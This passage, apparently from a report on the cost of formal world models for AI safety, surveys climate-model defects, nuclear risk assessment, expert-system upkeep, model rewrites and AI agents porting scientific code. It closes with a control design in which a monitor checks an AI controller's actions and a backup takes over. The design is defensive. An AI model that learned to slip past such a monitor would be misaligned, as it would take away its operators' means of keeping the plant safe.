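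A regulator also needs to know how likely a proof is to be wrong about the real system. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, builds on the idea of estimating the probability that a program is perfect, and lists ways formal verification can go wrong. To turn a proof into a reliability figure, an assessor would judge how much weight to give each of them. Those judgments would be harder to make for a model of society than for a program.

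Validation can be a large job in itself, as the weapons program's experiments and the F-35 simulator's three years of repairs and checks showed.

### Counting bugs in climate models

Code verification is easier to measure. In *Assessing climate model software quality*, Pipitone and Easterbrook (2012) counted defects, defined as any problem that developers had thought worth fixing, in an ocean model and two full climate models, which they did not name. They searched the developers' notes on each code change for words such as "bug", "fix" and "correction", and separately counted the formal bug reports that developers had resolved. They divided each count by the number of thousands of lines of code, excluding blanks and comments.

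For comparison, they did the same for well-known open-source programs, including Apache, which runs websites, and VTK, which draws scientific images. The table gives the median across versions, counting defects within six months of each release:

| Program | Fixes per thousand lines | Resolved bug reports per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean model | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Climate model A | 1.17 | 0.07 |
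| Climate model B | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Apache | 3.59 | 0.76 |
| VTK | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Commercial developers often regard two defects per thousand lines as very good, so the climate models did well. They clearly did better than Apache, but the comparison with VTK is less clear because VTK had about as many fixes as climate model A and fewer bug reports than any of the climate models.

Developers may have fixed few defects because few existed or because nobody found them. Pipitone and Easterbrook give reasons for both. The scientists who write the code also use it, and they review each other's changes closely. But they run only some of a model's many configurations, so faults in the others may go unnoticed. They may also ignore flaws that don't affect the science. One modeler said the climate has so many ways of moving energy around that a model can tolerate bugs. The centers that agreed to take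 part may also have been the ones that cared most about quality.

Faults are hard to find in any scientific program because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even a perfect program would differ somewhat from observations, so a small mistake can go unnoticed within the expected error. Pipitone and Easterbrook describe a study by Les Hatton in which nine programs that were supposed to process seismic data in the same way agreed to only one significant digit.

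seL4 gives some idea of what a more thorough search can find. The 160 defects in its C code come to about 18 per thousand lines, and nine out of ten of them came to light only through the proof. That code was new, so climate models in daily use probably contain fewer. Still, at the rates in the table a million-line model would need roughly 500 to 1,200 fixes around each release, and those are only the faults that somebody noticed.

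Nor does any defect count show whether a model's formulas for clouds are right.

### The nuclear precedent

Probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants comes closest to a hand-built safety model of a whole facility. Analysts begin by listing events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event, they draw a tree that branches at every safety system, depending on whether it works. They use another kind of diagram, a fault tree, to trace each system's failure back to broken parts and human mistakes. A full assessment estimates how often the reactor core would suffer damage, how much radioactive material would escape, and how it would harm people nearby.

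A computer can calculate the risk that a plant's two backup pumps both fail, but an engineer who knows the plant has to notice whether they share a power supply. Suppose each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If the pumps share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the combined risk is about ten times higher.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large assessment of this kind. It covered two reactor designs, took about three years and 70 person-years of work, and cost about $4 million, unadjusted for inflation. This was less labor than a typical ASCI weapons code needed, partly because the analysts modeled whether each system works instead of simulating everything inside it.

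Three years later, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Some failures were so rare that the analysts had little data, and human behavior in an emergency was hard to predict. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in early 1979, shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island.

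In 2011 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to assess the accident risk of an entire site, including two reactors, the pools that hold used fuel and the dry storage casks. It chose the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The staff planned to take about four years, but the first draft results for public comment appeared in 2022. Nuclear engineers had been making such assessments for decades, and the plant had complete design documents and years of operating records. A first attempt to model a hospital system or a national economy for safety purposes would have much less experience and data to draw on.

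### What a computer can check

A computer can check every step of a proof, show which proofs a change has broken, and recalculate a fault tree when a failure rate changes. Climate modelers already have computers compare a new version's output with the old version's, bit by bit, to confirm that a change meant only to tidy the code hasn't altered the results. These checks take little human labor once somebody has written the proofs and tests, and they get cheaper as computers and AI improve.

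Failure rates, rainfall formulas and the effects of a drug have to come from measurements. Where an experiment would be too slow, too dangerous or unethical, experts have to judge how far to trust evidence from similar cases. They also have to decide what the specification should forbid and which hazards to include in the model, because a proof covers only the hazards in the model.

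## Upkeep: staff, rewrites and lost knowledge

A model that passes every check at release won't stay correct for long without further work. Users find errors that the testers missed, and scientists learn more about the domain. The domain may also change, as when doctors start using a new drug. Computer makers move to new kinds of processors that run the old code slowly or not at all. The people who know the reasons behind the code's design retire or find other jobs.

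### A rule base that changed by half every year

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, had to model its own product list, which changed constantly. Customers ordered its VAX-11 computers from a wide range of parts, and some orders left out an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. DEC checked the orders with XCON, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists). XCON added missing parts and worked out where each component went in the cabinets. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version in 1980, with about 750 rules.

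When DEC formed a group to maintain XCON, which Carnegie Mellon had built, most of its members were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before it could take over, according to *R1 And Beyond* by Polit, who worked at DEC. Polit doesn't give the group's size, but says it had no time to look after a second expert system. DEC therefore had to train more people, and it eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

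XCON grew to 2,500 rules by about 1984 and 6,200 by 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year. That comes to about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. XCON still did its job well, but DEC was finding it harder to change.

Each rule in such a system has a condition and an action, and one rule's action can affect whether another rule's condition holds. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot of a cabinet and another does the same for a network card. The rules work in either order until DEC sells a network card that fits only in slot 1. The maintainer then has to change the disk rule too, along with any other rule that fills slots, and the description of the new card doesn't show which rules those are. Most pairs of rules don't interact, but somebody has to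 find the ones that do, and there are about 281,000 pairs that might affect each other among 750 rules and 19 million among 6,200.

DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. A formal world model would be somewhat easier to maintain, because a computer could list every rule that mentions slots and every proof that a change breaks. People would still have to decide how to correct the rules.

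### Estimating yearly upkeep

The original COCOMO includes a simple formula for upkeep:

$$\text{upkeep per year} = \text{effort to build} \times \text{share of the code that changes in a year}$$

Counting new code as change, about 50 percent of XCON changed each year, which is a high value. The Unified Model grew by about 6 percent a year around 2008, which gives a low one. Easterbrook estimated that a leading climate model took 1,000 person-years to build. If changing code takes as much work as writing it, upkeep of such a model would occupy between 60 and 500 people. The lower figure is close to the 50 developers that modelers in Paris had suggested to him. Total upkeep labor would match the labor of building the model after about 17 years at 6 percent a year, or after two years at 50 percent.

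This range is rough. The 6 percent leaves out rewrites of existing lines. Changing a rule can take much less work than writing one, or more if many other rules depend on it. The formula also leaves out the work of adapting to new hardware, which can force a team to rewrite code even when the science in it hasn't changed.

### Replacing the Unified Model

The Met Office has used the Unified Model for about 35 years and is now replacing the atmosphere part with a new model called LFRic.

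The main problem was the grid. The Unified Model places its points along lines of latitude and longitude, so they crowd together near the poles. When the points are 10 kilometers apart from north to south, those next to the poles are only about 12 meters apart from east to west. Bendall (2025), in *Design Aspects of the Met Office Dynamical Core*, points out that a wind of 50 meters a second crosses a thousand of these gaps in one four-minute time step. To keep track of this, the program has to move a lot of data between processors. Cutting the north-south spacing to 1 kilometer would make the problem much worse, because the gaps near the poles would shrink to around 10 centimeters.

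Older supercomputers could handle this, but newer ones gain speed by adding processors instead of making each one faster. Each processor has relatively little memory, so the machine spends more of its time moving data, as the Met Office explains in *LFRic*. Many new machines also combine ordinary processors with graphics processors (GPUs), which need differently organized code.

In 2011 the Met Office, two British research councils and a group of universities started GungHo, a five-year project to design a replacement for the part of the Met Office's model that solves the equations of motion. They chose a grid made by inflating a cube into a sphere, which spaces the points far more evenly than the existing grid. They also recommended separating the science code from the code that divides the work among processors.

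In LFRic, a scientist writes a small routine that computes, for example, the change in pressure within one column of air. The scientist also writes an algorithm that states which routines to apply to which quantities, in what order. A program called PSyclone then generates the code that splits the globe into columns, assigns them to processors and exchanges data between neighbors. When a new kind of computer arrives, programmers can adapt PSyclone and leave the science code mostly alone.

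A formal world model could use the same arrangement, so auditors could read the science without the machine-specific instructions. They would then have to trust the generator, unless somebody verified it as Leroy verified the CompCert compiler.

The original schedule was optimistic. Mullerworth's *From ENDGame to GungHo then LFRic* (2014) planned a first version of the atmosphere model for 2019 and operational use in 2022, but in 2026 the Unified Model was still producing the Met Office's global and British forecasts (Met Office, *Numerical weather prediction models*). An upgrade in January 2026 introduced the first working piece of the new system, which processes observations before they enter the model (Met Office, *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview*).

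The Met Office now aims to have LFRic-based weather forecasting ready by 2027 or 2028, five or six years later than in Mullerworth's plan. The next major versions of its global and regional models will be the first to use LFRic. In *Momentum*, its page on the wider software framework, the Met Office says it expects climate work to finish moving over in the early 2030s, about twenty years after GungHo began.

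The science accounts for little of that time. Bendall lists "change as little as possible" among the design principles, and the Met Office carried over the approximations for clouds, rain and other small-scale processes almost unchanged. By 2025 the new model's global results were close to those of the old one. But some input files and the software that combines observations with a previous forecast to produce a starting point still came from the old grid.

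Much of the remaining work concerns the software around the model. The Met Office's *The Next Generation Modelling Systems Programme* describes 17 areas of work, including ocean models, chemistry, graphics, training and the tools that compare forecasts with observations. The comparison software was over 20 years old and couldn't handle the new grid without a major rewrite, so the office adopted an American package instead. It also allowed four years to evaluate the new models. None of these accounts gives a total for staff, so the project's total labor in person-years can't be calculated.

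Moving to a new supercomputer also takes time. In the first year on its latest machine, the Met Office made stability its top priority and held back on making its models more complex, as it explains in *A year in the cloud*.

### E3SM's rewrite in C++

The US Department of Energy faced the same change in hardware. Its largest new supercomputers rely on GPUs, but E3SM's atmosphere model was mostly Fortran written for ordinary processors. In 2018 a team set out to replace it with a C++ version, according to E3SM's *Modeling at Exascale*. The team used Kokkos, a software library that lets the same code run efficiently on different kinds of processors.

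*SCREAM* (Donahue, 2024) reports that the work took the equivalent of six full-time staff about four and a half years, or 27 person-years. That labor was spread across many people. *E3SM C++ Atmosphere Model* (Bertagna, 2023) names 37 contributors from national laboratories, universities and a computer company. The first set of runs finished in December 2022.

This is one of the few documented figures for rewriting a large part of a climate model. It makes Easterbrook's guess of 50 person-years for copying a whole model look reasonable, though 27 is probably too low even for the atmosphere. An earlier project had spent three years, from 2016, showing that Kokkos worked for the equations of motion, and other projects paid for several components, including the code for sunlight and heat radiation. The new model also left out the calculation of airborne particles' effects, which it read from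 a file, and the usual approximation for thunderstorms, which its fine 3-kilometer grid made unnecessary.

The team made the job easier by first building a Fortran version with the same science to use as a template. They also stuck to proven formulas. If a team invents new formulas while translating the code, it can't easily tell whether a problem comes from the formulas or the translation. Bertagna, Beydoun and colleagues add in *Organizational Strategies that Helped SCREAM Win the Gordon Bell* that keeping the rewrite apart from the main model let the team take risks, because a failure wouldn't have ruined E3SM. The separation also made it harder to merge the two later.

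The rewrite probably took less time than LFRic for two reasons. E3SM's atmosphere model already used a grid based on a cube, so the team didn't have to replace it. The team was also building a research tool, which it could start using before everything around it was ready. The Met Office, by contrast, has to issue forecasts every day and can't let them get worse during the changeover.

By May 2025 the new model had completed a ten-year global simulation at 3-kilometer resolution, according to E3SM's *EAMxx Decadal Run* (2025). E3SM is also rewriting its ocean model in C++.

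### Code that nobody fully understands

Developers can't safely rewrite a program unless they know what it does and why. In *Writing a complex atmosphere model, for a complex group of people* (2025), Bertagna and Donahue describe how hard it was to learn this about E3SM. A developer with a question would be referred from one colleague to another, and then to someone who had retired long ago. For some parts, people knew how to use the code but not how it worked, so the team couldn't tell which features it had to copy and which it could redesign. The program also contained code that nobody had used for years, and variables with names like "jt2slv" because Fortran once limited the length of a line.

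People who can fill these gaps are hard to find because very few have mastered both atmospheric science and modern programming. Bertagna and Donahue found that programmers often saw only numbers in the model's output. They didn't know enough science to think of tests such as checking that a quantity never decreases where it should only rise. The scientists could have supplied such tests but didn't value them enough. These tests resemble the properties in a formal specification, so a formal world model would need people who have both skills and also know some logic.

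The E3SM project paired newcomers to C++ with experienced developers. Bertagna and Donahue warn against an arrangement in which scientists write code in a familiar language and programmers translate it, because neither group learns from the other. Even when a model separates two kinds of code, as LFRic does, the people who write them still need to understand each other's work.

German modelers have the same problem with old code. The national project natESM provides software engineers to work on Earth system models from across the country's research community. *Navigating legacy Earth System Model software* (Devulapalli, 2026), written by one of these engineers, describes Fortran from the 1990s with ambiguous names, outdated configuration files and broken code that nobody has removed.

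Supporting tools also become outdated. The Met Office's program for assembling its models from source code is written in a language that its developers no longer support well, according to a contract notice, *Implementation of FAB in Momentum Simulation Systems* (2026). The office chose a replacement about six years before the notice but was still seeking help to introduce it.

Keeping the necessary staff requires funding that lasts longer than a typical grant. DEC funded one of its expert-system groups for two years, then required the group to earn its budget from other departments. Polit thought this favored projects with quick results over work that could support many later applications. Upkeep has the same disadvantage, because successful maintenance gives a sponsor few visible results.

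Sharing a model spreads the cost. Australia and New Zealand are core partners in the Met Office's new framework, and *Momentum Partnership* lists South Korea, Poland, South Africa and the US Air Force as associates. But sharing also makes each center depend on budgets it doesn't control. The Met Office's new software for comparing forecasts with observations comes from the American National Center for Atmospheric Research, and another American center leads development of the framework the Met Office uses to feed observations into the model. If either center lost the staff who maintain this code, the Met Office would have to take over the work or find an alternative.

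### When the domain changes under a proof

The Met Office could spend more than fifteen years on a replacement because the old model kept producing useful forecasts. A safety proof, by contrast, can stop applying immediately. If a water company fitted the tank from the earlier example with a wider pipe that broke the assumed limit on inflow, the proof would no longer hold, even though the controller hadn't changed.

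The more facts a proof relies on, the sooner it is likely to stop being valid. Suppose half of the facts in a model change each year, as XCON's rules did, and that the changes are independent and spread evenly over the year. A proof that relies on 10 facts has a 56 percent chance of lasting a month, and one that relies on 100 has a 0.3 percent chance. If only 5 percent of the facts change each year, the second proof's chance rises to 65 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since real changes tend to cluster, but they are a reason to prefer small models and proofs that use few assumptions. Conservative bounds also help, because a proof remains valid after any change that stays within them.

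Someone also has to notice when a model needs updating. DEC knew about its new products before anyone could order them, but nobody gives advance notice that patients will start combining two drugs or that traders will find a new strategy. The operators of an AI system would therefore have to keep measuring whether the model's assumptions still held. When one failed, they would have to stop the system or restrict it to actions that didn't depend on that assumption until people had corrected and revalidated the model.

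That could take a long time if the people who understood the model had left. DEC's training program lasted about a year, long enough for half of XCON's rules to change.

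## How far AI has cut the labor

Nearly all the labor figures so far describe work by people. In 2026 several research groups had AI agents translate or write entire scientific models, and published enough detail to show what people still had to do. An agent here is a language model that can read files, run programs and act on the results over many steps.

### Seventeen commit days for an ocean model

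FESOM2 is a global ocean and sea ice model from Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ported the model's Fortran code to GPUs. The agent first translated the Fortran into C, then converted the C into C++ with Kokkos, the library that E3SM used for its atmosphere model.

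| Version | Files | Lines | Days with commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran original (core code for the chosen setup) | 109 | 73,991 | Not applicable |
| C | 73 | 20,010 | 10 |
| C++ with Kokkos | 78 | 30,663 | 7 |

A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. People can work on days without a commit, and several can work on the same day, so 17 days with commits aren't the same as 17 person-days. Koldunov and colleagues give no hours and say only that the port took "a matter of weeks". If all six authors had done nothing else for two months, which seems unlikely, the total would be one person-year, compared with 27 person-years for E3SM's C++ atmosphere.

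The two jobs weren't equally large. E3SM's team redesigned parts of its model, while the FESOM2 port covers a single setup. The complete FESOM2 has about 269,000 lines of code, including ocean biology and chemistry that this setup doesn't use. The port also can't yet save its state and resume a long run, and it lacks some of the physics that coupled climate runs need. These differences probably explain only part of the gap.

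Koldunov and colleagues had FESOM2 translated into C first because, in a direct translation to GPU code, the agent can get the arithmetic wrong or divide the work among processors wrongly, and the two mistakes are hard to tell apart. Once they trusted the C version, any difference between the C and C++ results on an ordinary processor had to come from the translation to C++. Writing the C version also required deciding which of the model's many options were active, which the agent had often guessed wrong.

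The most important instruction was to translate line by line and never improve anything. Koldunov had tried the port before and failed because small improvements accumulated. One replaced a lookup table with a formula that gave values of the wrong size. Another simplified the calculation of how heat and salt change water's volume, which made the depth of the ocean's surface layer wrong. The output looked plausible each time, and finding the cause took weeks. With a literal translation, nobody had to argue about the physics, because the Fortran ran stably and any difference in behavior meant an error in the port.

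### Finding the agent's mistakes

The team kept the C version of each routine inside the C++ program. The program could run both versions on the same data and record the largest difference, which had to be exactly zero on an ordinary processor. The whole C++ model then had to match the C model in every stored value over a simulated year of 17,280 time steps. The team allowed small differences on GPUs, because they add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

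The team could not get such an exact match between Fortran and C, because the compilers round differently too, so it compared five simulated years instead. The average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006°C, and the team detected no difference below 700 meters. Sea ice velocity agreed least well, with a correlation of about 0.92.

The worst mistake was a single wrong constant. It was 0.1 in the Fortran, but the agent wrote one billionth because it trusted an incorrect comment in the code. Short tests passed, but with the longer time steps of production runs, the central Arctic became unstable after about 110 simulated days. The team found the cause only after requiring the agent to quote the file and line for every constant it mentioned.

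Other mistakes came from dividing the ocean among processors. Each processor keeps copies of its neighbors' border points, but the agent sometimes wrote loops that updated only the processor's own points, so the copies went out of date and the results changed with the number of processors. A related mistake produced sea ice seven million meters thick.

People set the strategy, reviewed the agent's plans and changes, and recognized subtle physical errors that the tests had detected without showing the cause. Some of them had the advantage of having developed FESOM2, whereas E3SM's programmers had to work out what code by retired colleagues was for.

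### Land models and the limits of short tests

CLM-ml is a 19,000-line Fortran model of how layers of leaves exchange light, water and carbon with the air. In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026), Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine had AI agents translate it into JAX, a Python library that runs on GPUs and can compute gradients. Scientists can use gradients to see how much each result would change if they adjusted a constant, which makes tuning the model much faster.

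A program first mapped the dependencies between modules so the agents could translate each module after the ones it needed. The team ran the Fortran on fixed inputs and saved the outputs. For each module, one agent wrote the translation, another tested it against the saved outputs, and a third repaired it until the results agreed. A script restarted any agent that stopped too early.

Direct tests covered 32 routines in 10 modules. Much of the remaining code depended too heavily on other code to run separately, so the team checked it by running the full canopy model. Those runs also exposed errors the module tests had missed, such as connected arrays with mismatched shapes. The finished translation reproduced the original's results for a simulated month at one walnut orchard.

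Getting the gradients right took 48 bug fixes and 46 more sessions between April 1 and May 8, 2026. Where the model uses one of two formulas, JAX computes gradients for both, and this caused the most common bug, with 17 cases. If the unused formula divides by zero, JAX multiplies zero by infinity and the result is undefined. The fix, a small lower limit on the divisor, went into at least 35 places.

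The agents fixed 39 of the 48 bugs at the first attempt, and people had to restate the problem for the other nine. Human oversight took an estimated 10 to 15 hours, or 13 to 20 minutes a session. That estimate covers only the gradient repairs, not the translation or the design of the process. The repairs took this much oversight even though a program can check a gradient automatically, by raising and lowering a constant slightly, running the model each time and comparing the change in its output with the gradient.

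CLM-ml is a small relative of CLM5, the full land component of the American model CESM. In *CLM-JAX v3.2.46*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt CLM5 in JAX. They don't credit AI with writing the code, but their test would also work for an AI-written copy. They ran the original ten times, changing the starting soil temperature by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree each time. The spread among those runs shows how far rounding alone can make two correct copies differ. Over five simulated years, the new version generally stayed within that range for all 32 quantities compared.

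During development, some mistakes in quantities that the model updates yearly appeared only after a full simulated year. A team that relied only on module tests and short runs would have accepted a faulty copy.

The JAX version may also be easier to formalize, because a proof about a world model needs a mathematical function from the current state to the next. Fortran modules often share variables that any routine can change. In CLM-JAX, each process takes the current state as an explicit input and returns a new one, so a whole time step is a function of this kind.

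Other groups are applying the same approach to weather code. *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) covers CReSS, a model under development since 1998. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) introduces a system that checks each translated routine against the Fortran. Both workflows need the original code for comparison.

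### Rebuilding a program without its source code

An agent can sometimes recreate a program without seeing its source code. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI created with the evaluation group METR, AI models try to recreate 25 existing programs from their documentation and behavior. The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code or go online. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI says it hides about a third of the tests from the agent, so the agent can't pass by storing a list of answers.

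Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. It passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same work. At $228,000 per person-year, the engineer would cost between $8,800 and $75,000, or 35 to 300 times as much as the model. Gotree's code is public, so the model may have been trained on it. Epoch AI screened for memorization and doesn't think it dominated the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

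Larger programs were harder. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest benchmark score, 56 percent, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. At that rate of improvement, the 56 percent figure is probably out of date.

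### A new Earth system model in nine months

*legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Earth system model that agents wrote from scratch instead of translating an old one. The model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and users can swap grids or choose among more than 160 approximations for small-scale processes. After nine months, the project had about 620,000 lines of model code, 824,000 lines of tests, and 555,000 lines of scripts for running and analyzing simulations.

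Basic COCOMO with the organic constants gives 171 person-years for the model code alone. If all fifteen authors had worked on it full time for nine months, they would have spent about 11 person-years. The actual total could be much lower, since most of them presumably had other work. But agents may write longer code than people would, and the line count would then overstate what the agents achieved.

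Scientists wrote the plan and a specification that set rules such as which units to use and which quantities the model must conserve. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. An agent from OpenAI reviewed every substantial change and often found subtle errors. Automatic tests also rejected any routine that broke the specification, for example by using its own value for a physical constant.

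With AI agents, adding a new scheme for rain or turbulence took days, compared with the months or a year it can take in an established model. But without human direction, the agents wrote features nobody wanted, spent computing time on irrelevant work and lost track of the goal. People decided what to include, how to organize the model and which older program each part should reproduce.

Older programs supplied many of the correct results needed to check the new ones. In a simplified ocean basin, the new model's sea surface temperatures were within 0.005°C of those from NEMO, the European ocean model, after a year. Getting that close was difficult even with NEMO's source code available. The rates of change calculated by the two programs could agree to three or four digits across the open ocean but differ completely in a few cells beside underwater slopes. Those cells help set the strength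 of the current around Antarctica. The team found such errors by adding up the effects of each physical process over whole regions and comparing the totals.

Gentine and colleagues call legoESM a demonstration rather than a finished model and say it is less complex than the established ones. They expect that joining the components will cause the same problems other groups have had, such as slow drift in the Atlantic's circulation.

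The nine months also don't replace the 1,000 person-years that Easterbrook estimated for a leading climate model, because the agents started from decades of published equations, test cases and code. Even if AI eliminated the labor of writing and testing the final program, that would save only about 5 percent of his total. The saving on the rest depends on the kind of work. Agents can greatly speed up programming and trying out new ideas, but they can't replace measurements of clouds.

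### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Proofs show how far AI can compress calendar time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours:

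$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours.}$$

The agents' combined running time equals about 100 years of one agent working day and night, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. These aren't person-years, because an hour of an agent's work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a mathematician's, and many of the agents may have been exploring dead ends.

The 88 hours also don't include what people had worked out beforehand, the extent of which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The mathematician Terence Tao reported in November that Buckmaster and Alpöge had released their own heavily AI-assisted proof that month, for the case with no outside force. A computer can check that proof too.

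Cycorp and the weapons laboratories found that adding people to a large project soon stopped helping. A proof checker eases that limit because once it accepts a step from one agent, the others can build on that step without having to understand or trust the work behind it.

If an agent-hour were worth an hour of a proof engineer's time and the work divided perfectly, ten thousand agents would verify a million lines of code in 19 days under the earlier straight-line estimate of 2,300 person-years. Under the square-law estimate of 264,000 person-years, they would take six years. Real work wouldn't divide so well, since some steps have to wait for others, but agents may also turn out to be faster than people.

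Proving properties of software takes more preparation than proving a famous theorem. Mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would have to show, but for the seL4 operating-system kernel, people had to write the specification themselves and then find the invariants. AI agents can look for invariants by trial and error, because the proof checker rejects false ones. But the checker can't show that a specification permits too much, so someone still has to read the specification.

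### What an automatic check is worth

In all of these cases a computer could tell the agents when they were wrong. The checks had different limits:

| Case | Source of the right answers | Question the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FESOM2 | The Fortran original | Does FESOM2 describe the real ocean well? |
| CLM-ml | The Fortran original, and small changes to each constant | Do real leaves behave this way? |
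| MirrorCode | The original program's output | Does the program do what its users need? |
| legoESM | Older models, exact solutions and observations | How will the climate respond to conditions nobody has observed? |
| Navier–Stokes | A proof checker | How well do the equations describe a real fluid? |

Lahlou, Kudapa and colleagues did not yet have results for CLM-ml in *Neurosymbolic Translation Pipeline of CLM-ml to JAX*, but they presented success rates from another study of AI translation. In that study, 45 to 73 percent of translations were correct on the first attempt, and 80 to 92 percent were correct after two or three rounds of testing and repair.

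CLM-ml had 73 modules to translate. At the first-attempt rates, 20 to 40 of them would contain errors, and without tests a person would have to find them by reading the code. After the repairs, 6 to 15 would still be wrong, but the tests would show which ones. The same slides forecast time savings of 75 to 85 percent, but the later paper doesn't say how long the translation would have taken by hand.

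Gentine and colleagues expect tests, benchmarks and reference data to become the main record of what climate scientists know, because AI agents can rewrite the code with little effort. If they are right, fields with few benchmarks will benefit less from AI. They say good test cases are scarce in areas such as land, sea ice, and the chemistry and biology of the Earth system.

Their own land model shows how hard it can be to judge success in such an area. Many of its formulas describe living things and come from observation instead of physical law. The agents checked that the model conserved water and energy, then compared it with measurements from several towers and with global patterns. It met the criteria within a few rounds, except that evaporation was too strong and dried out the soil. This quick success could mean that the land was easier to model than the atmosphere or the ocean, or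 that the tests were easier to pass.

### Work without a reliable check

*Can AI agents understand the physics behind Earth System Model code?* is a pilot benchmark built from changes that developers made to land and ocean models. Each task starts from a description of the physics. In the first part, an AI model has to find the files that need changing. Claude Opus 4.7 picked exactly the right files in 77 percent of 39 tasks for the land model Noah-MP. On 11 tasks for CLM5, no AI model did better than 45 percent.

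In the second part, the AI model gets the right files and has to write the change. No model reproduced the developers' code exactly on any task. The benchmark also measures how much the model's code overlaps with the developers', from 0 to 1. In one of its better runs, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 for bug fixes but only 0.07 for replacing one physics scheme with another, which often means writing new routines.

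These scores aren't success rates, because a patch that looks nothing like the developers' could be just as good. Experts have to judge whether each patch is right, and they haven't reviewed any of the listed runs. This takes a specialist's time for every answer, whereas MirrorCode can score thousands of tests overnight.

Agents have also started writing new approximations for climate models. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (2026), agents rebuilt published formulas as JAX code and then proposed new ones that obey physical constraints. The formulas were tested against reference simulations. This work is closer than translation to the research that made up most of Easterbrook's 1,000 person-years. However, a formula that closely matches a flawed reference simulation will have the same flaw. For models that guide decisions about weather or climate,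 the paper recommends independent review and tests under conditions outside the range the agents worked with.

Robotics researchers are using agents to build simulated worlds from scratch. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), an agent researches a scenario and works through the equations, then builds the scene and programs any physics that the simulation software lacks. Four other agents each check one group of criteria and send back reports until the builder has fixed the faults. This setup resembles the adversarial review in legoESM. However, if the agents all learned the same wrong fact, for example about friction, they could all approve the resulting error.

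*WorldAgent* (2026) describes a similar system, which checks each step of the construction and revises its plan when a step fails. Its limits include imperfect guesses about physical properties, such as how heavy or slippery an object is, and the resources needed to check complete motions. It also has to approximate some effects, including fracture and burning. An agent can often detect that a simulated cup has fallen through a table, but somebody has to measure how hard a real cup must hit the floor before it breaks, or find an existing measurement.

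Even good agreement with existing data is weak evidence about conditions nobody has tried. Gentine and colleagues tested ten schemes for tropical storm clouds at three sea surface temperatures, about 22, 27 and 32°C. They tuned each scheme to do as well as possible across all three temperatures, but three of the schemes still became markedly worse as the water warmed. There are no observations of a tropical ocean that warm everywhere, so the team had to judge the schemes against its own, more detailed simulations.

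## Estimating the effort for a safety-relevant domain

Nobody has built a formal world model of a large domain, so an estimate has to combine past cases that each resemble one part of the job. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the property to prove, including how long it has to hold.
2. Draw the boundary of the domain. For everything outside it, state the range of effects it may have on the inside.
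3. Choose the past case that most resembles the model, and start from its labor.
4. Add proof, validation and yearly upkeep, each from its own past cases.
5. Reduce each kind of work separately to allow for AI.
6. Convert the result to calendar time, and check whether any experiment or observation takes longer than that.

The fifth step needs a set of assumptions:

| Kind of work | AI divides the human labor by |
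|---|---|
| Writing code and proofs | 10 to 100 |
| Working out what to model | 1 to 3 |
| Validation | 1 to 2 |

The range for code is a cautious estimate based on Epoch AI's test, in which rebuilding a biology toolkit cost 35 to 300 times less with AI. The table applies the same saving to large proofs about software, which is an assumption because nobody has measured it. The other two ranges are guesses. Agents can read the literature and try out many candidate models, but they can't speed up physical processes such as the wear of a pump.

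In the cases below, each low estimate combines the smallest job with the largest saving, and each high estimate does the opposite. All figures exclude computing charges.

### A controller in a known plant

Suppose an AI system runs a water treatment plant by setting the pump speeds and the chlorine dose. We want to prove that no tank overflows and that the chlorine level in the outgoing water stays between two limits. The domain ends at the plant's pipes. The model allows any demand for water from outside, up to the capacity of the mains.

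Ammann describes an arrangement that suits this case, with an AI system as the main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Before each action, the monitor uses the world model to calculate the worst state the plant could reach. If the backup could still bring the plant to safety from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over. The proof has to cover the model, the monitor and the backup, but not the AI system, which may be far too complicated to verify.

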